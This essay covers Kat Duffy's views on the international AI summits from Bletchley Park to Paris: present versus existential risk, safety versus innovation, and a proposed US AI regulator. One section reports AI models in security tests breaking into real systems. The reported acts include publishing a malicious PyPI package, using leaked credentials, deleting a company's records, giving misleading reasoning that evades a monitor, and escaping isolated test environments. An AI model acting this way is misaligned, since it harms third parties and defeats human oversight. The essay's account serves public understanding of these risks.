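# Kat Duffy on the International AI Summits from Bletchley Park to Paris

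## Kat Duffy and the three summits

Kat Duffy is senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US foreign policy think tank, and directs LEAD AI, a CFR program on how governments and companies use artificial intelligence. Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Duffy has spoken publicly since 2023 about questions the summits raised, including which of AI's risks governments should address, whether safety rules hold back innovation, and whether countries can govern the technology together.

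### From digital rights to AI

Duffy came to AI policy from digital rights, the field that deals with free expression, privacy and safety online. According to the CFR staff biography, *Kat Duffy*, Duffy's international career began in Colombia with the UN refugee agency. At the US State Department and in nonprofits, Duffy later oversaw more than $100 million in foreign assistance and philanthropy for democracy, rights and governance programs, focusing particularly on digital rights and holding technology platforms to account. Some of the work paired private cybersecurity firms with high-risk civil society groups in emerging markets, then a new kind of arrangement. The digital rights and security work reached more than 90 countries, according to a shorter World Economic Forum profile, also titled *Kat Duffy*.

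Duffy also served for five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which helps technology companies respect free expression and privacy when governments press them to hand over user data or remove content. Duffy then directed the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web at the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, and published its report, *Scaling Trust on the Web*. Duffy moved to CFR in 2023. The Org's *Kat Duffy*, a third-party profile, dates the move to August, about three months before the first summit.

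LEAD AI is the most recent of these posts. CFR's page for the program, *LEAD AI*, opens with "AI deployment is foreign policy." The program brings together company executives, engineers, officials and civil society leaders. Its questions include what trustworthy use of AI looks like in practice and whether trustworthiness could set American AI apart from other countries' AI. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation fund the program.

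Duffy's career has mostly concerned what companies and governments do to people who have little power over either, with little work on the technical side of AI safety. Duffy's views on AI grew out of that focus.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. CSET (2023), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that senior officials from 28 governments attended, along with technology developers and researchers. A British speaker at a Brookings (2023) event later that month said more than 150 representatives attended.

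In *Cyber Week in Review*, a weekly CFR news digest, Duffy (2023) listed US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister in China's science ministry, among the summit's attendees. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hoped that the UK could act as an intermediary between Washington, Brussels and Beijing. But his deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it would not be appropriate for China to attend every session, though it was unclear which sessions he meant.

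The main document was the Bletchley Declaration. By CSET's count, all 28 attending states signed it, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed as well. The signatories acknowledged the danger posed by frontier models but took on no legal duties.

The summit also had more practical results than the declaration. The United States and the UK each said they would launch an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Participants backed a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so that later meetings could start from a shared account of the evidence. Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, a report for Time, that there were few details about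 this promise.

Sunak made a bigger claim for the summit. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, quoted the prime minister as saying that its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity." That is hard to reconcile with a set of voluntary promises. An enforceable measure came from Washington that week, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the Monday before the summit. As Duffy's digest explained, the order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of frontier models run safety tests and share the results with the government.

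The same digest reported that critics complained that a summit on frontier models was too limited and that it left out too many independent AI researchers. It also reported that participants agreed that AI-driven disinformation was among the most important and immediate threats from AI. That conclusion is a little odd for a summit on frontier models, because disinformation does not need one.

### Seoul, May 2024

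South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it a "mini summit," held partly online and partly in Seoul. It listed the themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity, whereas the first summit had dealt only with safety. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak led a virtual session for national leaders on the first day. Digital ministers, ambassadors, companies and some civil society groups met in person on the second day, and a separate conference, the AI Global Forum, ran alongside with mostly the same participants.

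Leaders at the summit adopted the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative, and Inclusive AI, which *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) places first among the summit's results. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it was not binding.

The second result was a network of AI safety institutes. Duffy and Fendorf (2024) wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* that the US Commerce Department had launched the network on the first day, and that the United States, the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office would take part, with other countries likely to join. China, which had signed at Bletchley Park, was not on that list. The network gave the institutes announced six months earlier a way to work together between summits.

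Google, Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies also made public, voluntary commitments that no law enforces. The boldest, as Duffy and Fendorf described it, was to shut down their most advanced models if they could not control certain extreme risks. The companies did not specify those risks, which weakens the promise a good deal because each company can decide for itself which risks count as extreme, and therefore whether it has broken the promise.

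Seoul was also the first summit to discuss the scientific report. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, was one of ten academic and civil society bodies invited. It recorded that one session discussed the interim version's findings and early work by the safety institutes. Duffy and Fendorf remarked that civil society had a much smaller presence than at Bletchley Park, and that most of the non-governmental participants were large AI developers.

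South Korea, the host country, had itself failed to pass domestic AI legislation before the summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* calls this a "sobering reminder" of how hard it is to turn pledges into law.

### Paris, February 2025

By the time of the third summit, Donald Trump had become US president and repealed Biden's executive order. France hosted the meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and dropped "safety" from the title, calling it the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adoption, and the new name was the clearest sign of a shift in the whole series.

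The gathering was broader than its predecessors. Nelson (2025) delivered *Three Fallacies*, a speech at the Élysée Palace, to a summit that drew heads of state, leaders of international organizations, academics and artists as well as company chiefs. CFR's *Daily News Brief* (2025) listed US Vice President JD Vance, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and von der Leyen among the guests. French President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce $113 billion of investment in France's AI sector.

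The closing document was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its signatories pledged to work toward AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy" and "sustainable for people and the planet." New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported 60 signatory countries, though other published counts differ by a few. About twice as many governments signed the statement as had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

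Two important earlier signatories, the United States and the UK, did not sign the declaration. The UK had started the series, and the United States was home to many of the companies whose models the first summit was about. The text was again not binding, so neither signing nor refusing had legal consequences. Groups that monitor AI safety objected instead that the declaration paid less attention than earlier summits had to guardrails, meaning limits on how companies build AI or how people use it. They gave this warning days before the summit, based on a leaked draft.

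The series has gone on since, with a fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### What Duffy said, and when

Duffy's public statements match this calendar only loosely. The earliest relevant one is a panel discussion at a CFR conference for younger members, CFR's *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. One panelist, Camille François, a specialist in online safety then leading a French initiative on AI and democracy, mentioned leaving for the UK summit in a week, which dates the event to late October 2023. Duffy chaired the panel and spent much of the hour asking questions, but also gave opinions several times. These included a plea to look at "existent" risk, meaning harm that AI is already doing or is about to do, and a warning about voluntary principles. Duffy chose not to focus on current US policy because it would look different within days. The remarks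 were made before the summit, so they are good evidence of Duffy's concerns going into Bletchley Park but not of Duffy's view of the outcome.

Duffy is known to have written directly about a summit only in the two issues of *Cyber Week in Review* from 3 November 2023 and 24 May 2024. Both need to be read carefully because they are short news summaries that other people worked on. The first also credits an intern, and Kyle Fendorf, a CFR research associate, shares the byline of the second. The November issue reports the critics' view that Bletchley Park was too narrow but does not endorse it. The May issue's remark about civil society in Seoul is closer to a judgment and fits Duffy's long work with such groups, but it is still reporting.

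Between those two summits, Duffy gave her fullest account of how AI should be governed in an interview with James M. Lindsay for the podcast *The President's Inbox*. CFR released the interview, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy* (2024), on 13 February. Duffy discussed corporate power, innovation, the US Congress and courts, and lower-income countries, and mentioned a possible UN treaty and the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI. She did not mention any of the AI summits, although the one at Bletchley Park had taken place only three months earlier. CFR takes no institutional positions on policy, so the opinions in the interview are Duffy's own.

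There is nothing comparable on Paris. The weekly digest could not have covered the summit in the usual way, because the last issue listed on CFR's *Net Politics* blog is dated 20 December 2024. CFR's articles from the days after the summit include none by Duffy, and the expert quoted in its news brief on the day the summit closed was Adam Segal, another fellow. Duffy may have commented in an interview or a press briefing, but no such comment has been found, nor has a signed article by Duffy on any of the three summits.

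Duffy continued to write about AI after Paris. The CFR page for LEAD AI lists an article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, "Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI: Starving Science," whose title refers to the US budget bill of 2025. In January 2026, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and four other CFR fellows, reviewed the challenges ahead in governance, adoption and geopolitical competition. On 1 October 2026, CFR published Duffy's answers to questions that teachers had gathered from their students, on topics including human extinction, the concentration of power and competition with China. The answers, the most recent of these pieces, are brief and written for a school audience. Duffy was more direct about extinction than in 2023, answering with a plain no when asked whether to fear the end of humanity.

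## Which risks a summit should address: present harms or extinction

People in AI policy nearly always use "x-risk" to mean existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Duffy questioned this usage at the CFR panel a week before Bletchley Park, asking, "why aren't we looking at existent risk as opposed to existential risk?"

Duffy asked her question straight after a talk by Camille François, who had described two camps in AI governance, one worried about immediate harms such as discrimination and the other about machines that might one day replace humans. Duffy added the play on words and the suggestion that attention was going to the wrong place. Her question got no real answer that morning because nobody on the stage argued for the second camp. François and Jared Dunnmon, formerly of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, both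 said they leaned toward immediate harms, and the third panelist, Michael Chui of McKinsey, did not choose.

### Duffy's case for existent risk

Duffy's case is spread across several remarks from the same hour. AI systems learn from information that unequal societies have produced, so they absorb those inequalities, including ideas about whose knowledge counts. The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez gave a shorter version at a 2025 conference on gender and technology, summarizing the root cause of AI bias as "Garbage in, garbage out," according to Harvard Magazine's *Taking the Fight for Equality into the AI Era* (2025).

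Duffy worried that AI would speed up and scale up marginalization. A biased model can affect more people than a prejudiced official at one desk, because it can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it. Duffy also worried that governments that work by deliberation and consensus would not keep pace.

People affected by these harms also know things that governments need to know. Duffy called this "lived expertise," the knowledge of how bias will affect you, and wanted governments to count it as a form of AI talent. She gave the brief example of being a Dalit in India rather than a Brahmin. Dalits, whom others long treated as untouchable, are at the bottom of the caste system, and Brahmins are at the top. An engineer in California who tests a model for bias by race and gender could miss caste bias that a Dalit user would probably notice.

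Governments were mostly thinking about "sticks," or ways to constrain AI, and Duffy wanted more "carrots" too. Governments could use existing programs and outreach to work with the communities most at risk before the harm arrived, though Duffy did not say what a carrot would look like in practice. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a written interview, Duffy asked Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence about bias in the data behind language models and about priorities for governance. Chowdhury was more specific, proposing that every investment in a new AI capability be matched by an equal investment in reducing the resulting harms. She also suggested "bias bounties," which reward members of the public for finding a model's biases.

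Besides bias, Duffy worried about another existent risk, fake video, which she raised when an audience member asked what kept the panelists up at night. She said tools that only governments once had would soon cost $1.99 in an app store. She feared the "liar's dividend," a term she credited to the legal scholar Danielle Citron and a colleague. It means that once anything could be fake, people can dismiss something true and awful as a fabrication. She expected the problem to spread as language models improved in more languages, including to countries with weaker courts and fewer news organizations able to check a story.

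This is a persuasive case for taking present harms seriously, but a much less persuasive one against working on existential risk, because someone could accept every step and still want one summit on the most dangerous models. Justifying the words "as opposed to" would take a further argument, either that extinction is too unlikely to plan for or that attention to it takes attention away from everything else.

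### What Bletchley Park covered

Kamala Harris made much the same complaint in a speech at the US embassy on the summit's first day. The vice president described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank, called this a diplomatic version of a criticism that others made more angrily. Some civil society groups thought that powerful companies had co-opted AI safety. Most of the groups in town for the summit had not been invited and were meeting at the British Library instead, which added to the anger.

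Writing the following week, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council praised the declaration but thought the agenda had moved toward catastrophic risk partly because of the influence of US technology companies. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on vague, distant dangers than on misinformation, copyright or threats to elections. Hall and Ray wanted the next two summits, in South Korea and France, to set aside time to engage the big technology companies on harms that communities already face.

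The declaration is broader than its critics implied. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories list fairness, bias mitigation, privacy, human rights and deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important." They then turn to frontier AI, where they name deliberate misuse and problems of control and express particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but do not use the words "existential" or "extinction." A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, so the governments could sign without taking a view on human extinction.

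But the signatories treated the two groups of risks differently. They welcomed work going on elsewhere on bias and fairness, but set an agenda for themselves on frontier AI, with shared research, safety testing and further summits.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) has the same imbalance. Participants discussed the damage that models trained on discriminatory data can do. They said that current harms needed as much energy and urgency as frontier risks, and that work on one did not exclude work on the other. Yet the risks they recognized as "particularly pressing" were misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability. Duffy's contrast is therefore too sharp to describe what governments said at the summit, though it describes what they agreed to do more accurately.

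### The case for a narrow summit

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the summit "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). The UK had won over China as well as Brazil, India and Indonesia, and the two new safety institutes were meant to be the first in a global network. Cuéllar considered the scientific panel under Yoshua Bengio most important, since it could grow into a permanent body that told every government what advanced models could do. Cuéllar also valued the meetings, because many of the ministers, diplomats and company leaders had never met before.

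The achievement was real, but there are two reasons to discount Cuéllar's praise a little. Carnegie staff had advised the UK on the summit and argued for some of the same results, so he was partly judging his own institution's work. He also described what China and the others signed as a joint commitment to test models before release. The declaration, which had the widest support of the summit's documents but was also the vaguest, contains no such commitment. According to the chair's summary, "a number of countries" and the companies agreed to the testing plan separately, on the second day.

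Cuéllar also reported that some delegates urged the summit not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs. According to him, people disagreed about how to address these issues, but few denied their importance.

A more direct answer to Duffy is that a summit does not have to cover everything. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense and security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Bletchley Park complemented work on wider social issues at the United Nations, the G20, the OECD and elsewhere. He thought the summit was unusual in taking seriously the possibility that AI companies would succeed in building systems as capable as people. Extreme risks also call for specialists in security and in the technology itself. He expected that handling those risks together with inclusion and social harm in one meeting would cause confusion, increase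 tension between the communities working on each and weaken the results for both.

His account of Paris supports his argument. Speakers there dismissed existential risk as science fiction, but discussion of current harms was "also notably muted." If present harms had been neglected because extinction took up all the time, they should have received more attention when extinction dropped off the agenda. They did not, at least at that summit, and the time went to investment and growth instead.

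The division of labor works less well, though, for countries outside the existing groups. CSIS listed nine countries at Bletchley Park, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, three of the main groups that discuss AI's wider effects. For those governments, dealing with bias elsewhere mostly meant going to the UN. UK officials gave the existing groups' limited membership as one reason to hold a new summit, and it is also a reason to put more on that summit's agenda.

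### Is loss of control too speculative?

The disagreement is largely about whether loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people did not intend and cannot reliably stop, is too speculative to take diplomatic time away from harms that are already visible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argued for dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers had fewer resources. That position was reasonable in July 2025 but has become harder to defend since.

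According to CSIS, delegates at Bletchley Park regarded the AI systems of the day as "relatively easily controlled." Cuéllar heard from a private-sector delegate who thought that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might behave in rogue ways that people would struggle to control, and this has now happened in a mild form.

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

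In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to put a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it anyway, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

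Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided this was too generous. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning was misleading.

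None of this is close to extinction. The models were running without their usual safeguards and had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to escape oversight. It thinks properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

Not every case resulted from a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Britain launched the UK AI Security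 Institute at Bletchley Park under a slightly different name, so the narrow summit helped create a body that later caught the kind of behavior the summit focused on.

These incidents also make it harder to separate existent from existential risk. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted suffered a present harm caused by a failure of control. Extinction is still an extrapolation from much smaller events, and people can reasonably disagree about how far to extrapolate. But loss of control is no longer too speculative for a summit, and governments are already under pressure to discuss it. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Duffy's colleague Chris McGuire describes mounting calls for a US-China safety agreement, though he thinks one is extremely unlikely for now.

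Evidence of the harms people cause with AI has also grown. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Is Supercharging Cyber Scams and Human Trafficking in Southeast Asia*, by Rita Fernández, describes criminal networks that use AI to deceive fraud victims and to traffic people into the centers that run the scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. These cases support Duffy's view that existent risk is serious. They also overlap with the Bletchley agenda, which included misuse and cybersecurity from the start. Bias, the present harm Duffy discussed most in 2023, fits that agenda least well.

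Duffy has kept the same priority. In her October 2026 answers to students for CFR, she said she was "way less worried about the survival of the species" than about how quickly people will use AI in ways that affect other people. Her list of worries has changed somewhat, and concentrated economic, political and technological power now comes first. Next come criminals, militias and hackers, and then the difficulty of telling fact from fiction, which is close to her 2023 concern about the liar's dividend. She doesn't name bias, but she applies her earlier reasoning about it to schools, where she said AI is less a solution for a broken system than "an accelerator for that breakage."

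Every danger on the list involves people misusing AI or the power it gives them. The list omits the danger of a model doing damage nobody asked for, although Anthropic had published its assessment three weeks earlier. It would still be unfair to read the list as a full ranking of risks.

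## Whether safety rules hold back innovation: the change of emphasis in Seoul and Paris

At Bletchley Park, the debate was about which risks governments should address. By the Paris summit fifteen months later, it was about cost and whether safety rules would slow down an industry that many governments wanted at home. In a podcast interview that CFR released in February 2024, before the Seoul and Paris summits, Duffy rejected the idea that a country has to choose between safety and innovation. She also argued that companies' own oversight protects investors rather than the public. She is not known to have commented on the change of emphasis at either summit.

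### How the emphasis moved

The emphasis changed much more in Paris than in Seoul, where the change was mostly in wording. The Seoul hosts put innovation and inclusivity next to safety, but the companies' promises there were still about extreme risks.

Seven months before the Paris summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a report by a French government commission on AI, whose leader was also organizing the summit. The commission largely dismissed the risks as hype. It suggested that talk of danger was helping to justify barriers to entry, which would leave the dominant companies, most of them American, in control of AI. This argument is serious because a large company can absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than a start-up can, and France's AI companies are mostly start-ups.

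Much of the €109 billion that Macron announced for French AI was to come from foreign investors such as the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that "you had to squint" to find anything about safety in the 799-word closing statement. DGA Group, a consultancy, wrote in its briefing *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that safety had moved to side events and economic nationalism had taken its place.

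US Vice President JD Vance made the case against regulation most bluntly. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He complained about the cost of Europe's digital laws. Like the French commission, he distrusted the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, and he said governments should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained.

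His speech is the closest the United States came to explaining why it refused to sign the closing statement. The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* linked the American and British refusals to a new enthusiasm for unbridled development, and contrasted the statement's call for international governance with fears that heavy regulation would hurt competitiveness. But the British government gave different reasons. The BBC reported at the time that the government had concerns about national security and global governance, and a spokesperson said the text did not deal sufficiently with the harder security questions. So Britain objected at least partly because the statement was too weak.

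A few days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a poor result for someone with Duffy's priorities, because the most prominent safety institute kept its work on severe risks and gave up some of its work on present harms.

Opinions of Paris depended largely on what people had thought of Bletchley Park. An article on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade, called the summit a success because it ended the focus on AI risk and shifted attention to innovation and the public good. Mark MacCarthy of Brookings also welcomed the move away from extinction risk, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favored light regulation. The RUSI commentary argued instead that Paris had "pivoted to boosterism" and abandoned the caution of the earlier meetings. Judging by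 the summit statement itself, the critics have the stronger case. Ending a discussion of risk is an achievement only if the risk was small or someone else was dealing with it.

### The "false dichotomy"

A year before Vance spoke, Duffy had argued against a view like his. She called the idea that any guardrail constrains innovation a "false dichotomy." She said that limits on a creative process push people to be creative in other ways, and that they can also speed up the work by streamlining investment and reducing waste.

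She gave no example of a guardrail that had done this. She came closest earlier in the interview, when she discussed the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court was then deciding whether to end the doctrine. Duffy warned that if it did, every question about a future AI act might have to go through the courts. Judges would reach different answers, she said, businesses would not know what the law required, and innovation would suffer. The court overturned the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit.

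Her point about Chevron is good, but it supports clear rules over unclear ones. Someone who wants no AI act at all could agree with it and reply that without an act, there is nothing to interpret.

Vinh Nguyen, a colleague of Duffy's at CFR and formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, makes a better argument for the same conclusion in *Assuring Intelligence*. Nguyen disputes that governance is a barrier to innovation and compares AI with aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, where the United States built systems that let people trust what they were buying. Few passengers can inspect an aircraft, and fewer would fly without outside checks. If hospitals and banks are holding back from AI for a similar reason, credible testing would increase sales. That is plausible for large, cautious customers, but less so for a chatbot that people already use without such assurance.

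Duffy's position is also more moderate than the phrase "false dichotomy" suggests. In the same interview she said that the United States lacked "what many would perceive as the barriers to innovation" in Europe, where companies have to comply with so many requirements, and she called this "a healthy tension." The word "tension" implies that rules have some downside. The two remarks are compatible if she means that some guardrails help innovation and others hinder it, so governments have to look at each one. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish which guardrails help and which hinder, so Vance could accept it and still say that Europe's rules hinder innovation.

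Duffy gave her most concrete example much later, on a panel at Johns Hopkins University on 11 September 2026, transcribed in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). Asked what Congress should do about AI, she recommended "returning to the fundamentals," such as openness, due process and accountability. She pointed to a data center in Memphis that had produced "terrible results" for people living nearby. Rules to protect them already existed, but officials had cut the permitting process short in the rush to support AI. She also wanted Americans to know who was financing the technology, because private capital is so opaque that many innovators do not know where their own funding comes from.

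Memphis is strong evidence that rules can protect people, but only weak evidence that they speed things up, since whoever cut the process short presumably did so to save time. The better lesson is that saving time this way harms someone, in this case the neighbors.

By then a version of Duffy's view had spread to people who are usually wary of regulation. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), by Daniel Castro, opens with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and estimated the risk at above 10 percent. As his title indicates, Castro wants AI to be safer without slowing its progress. Duffy would not object to that aim, and the remaining disagreement is over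 which measures would achieve it.

### Investor risk and societal risk

Duffy's second argument applies whether or not rules slow companies down. She said in 2024 that most AI governance in the United States was corporate governance, meaning the rules and oversight by which a company is run. But corporate governance "is designed to manage investor risk." It is not designed to manage risk to society and may even hinder efforts to do so.

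Lindsay, the host, asked on behalf of his libertarian friends why the government should not just get out of the way. Duffy answered that a company's job is to make money for its shareholders or investors. Where there is little money to make, she said, the market is "almost guaranteed to fail," and government should find and fill those gaps. Her examples included gaps in research and data, and languages with much less text online than English.

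In the same interview, Duffy gave a fuller example from social media. Many of the elections due in 2024 were in countries that brought the companies little revenue. Duffy said American diplomats had sometimes stepped in, for instance to tell a company that ethnic violence was rising in Cameroon and that it was not following its own moderation policies there. Large American platforms can find and remove content very quickly when they focus on it, as they have with live video of shootings. So the companies were able to moderate posts in Cameroon but lacked a commercial reason to do so.

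Duffy also blamed Congress. At a Senate hearing shortly before the interview, several senators had told technology executives that Congress could not pass laws because the companies kept blocking them. She called this a "tremendous self-own." The senators were attacking a business model built on collecting people's data, and Congress had failed for decades to pass the federal privacy law that would have changed it.

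### Have AI companies restrained themselves?

The Seoul summit set up a fair test of this argument. Sixteen AI companies, later joined by four more, each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, each company was to explain how it would measure severe risks, at what point it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do if they reached that point.

Most signatories published their frameworks, some a little late. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, was not on the list, and neither were IBM, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they made the promise.

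Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, which is better than a cynic would have predicted for a voluntary promise. But publishing a framework is the easy part, and a company can rewrite one. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revision allows for the competitive pressure Duffy worried about.

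A harder test came in the autumn of 2026, when companies paused or delayed training and held back models over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its safety chief said fell short of company standards in alignment tests. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the training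 delay.

These decisions count against any claim that companies will never put safety before revenue. They also complicate Duffy's first argument, because at least some guardrails slow a company down, even when it chooses them itself. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But the restraint was limited, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and the company released a successor to the shelved model in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is close to what Connor Martin, a fellow at CFR, had expected. In mid-September, when the heads of rival companies were calling for restraint, he wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their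 competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

The pauses also dealt with dangers to both investors and the public. A model that breaks into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so investor risk and societal risk align. The two risks do not align in Cameroon, or for speakers of a language with few paying users, and none of the pauses was about such harms. Duffy's second argument is therefore weaker for loss of control than for the present harms she had in mind.

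### A regulator modeled on Wall Street

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 23 July CFR published a response by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Elham Tabassi directs the AI initiative at Brookings and was previously the chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

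Under the Hassabis plan, companies would submit frontier models up to thirty days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required to sell the model in the United States.

The three authors thought this arrangement could be reasonable, but that its success would depend on the details. Their first concern was that companies would pay their own evaluators, much as banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but conflicts of interest among the public governors can still pull a board away from public priorities.

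An AI evaluator would also have problems that FINRA has never had. Its findings could be national security secrets, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. Today evaluators see only what companies choose to show them, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. The science of evaluation is also immature. Models become too capable for the tests, and a certificate may no longer describe a system that changes after it is issued.

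Nguyen and colleagues proposed splitting the work into three parts with separate funding:

- Neutral money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested."
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. The defense research organization RAND could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil and political rights.

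Companies would have to commit in a single agreement to fund the work for several years and to provide access to their models, including unreleased models they use internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw one or the other. Test results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details. The proposal also included seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protected funding for tests of effects on rights such as privacy.

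Three people signed the article, so it is impossible to say which ideas were Duffy's, but her 2024 arguments appear throughout. The rule that no AI company's money should influence the standards follows from her distinction between investor risk and societal risk. Duffy and her co-authors also warn that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They support the "false dichotomy" argument with a commercial reason it lacked in 2024, that a trusted American seal of approval could help American models compete abroad against cheaper rivals.

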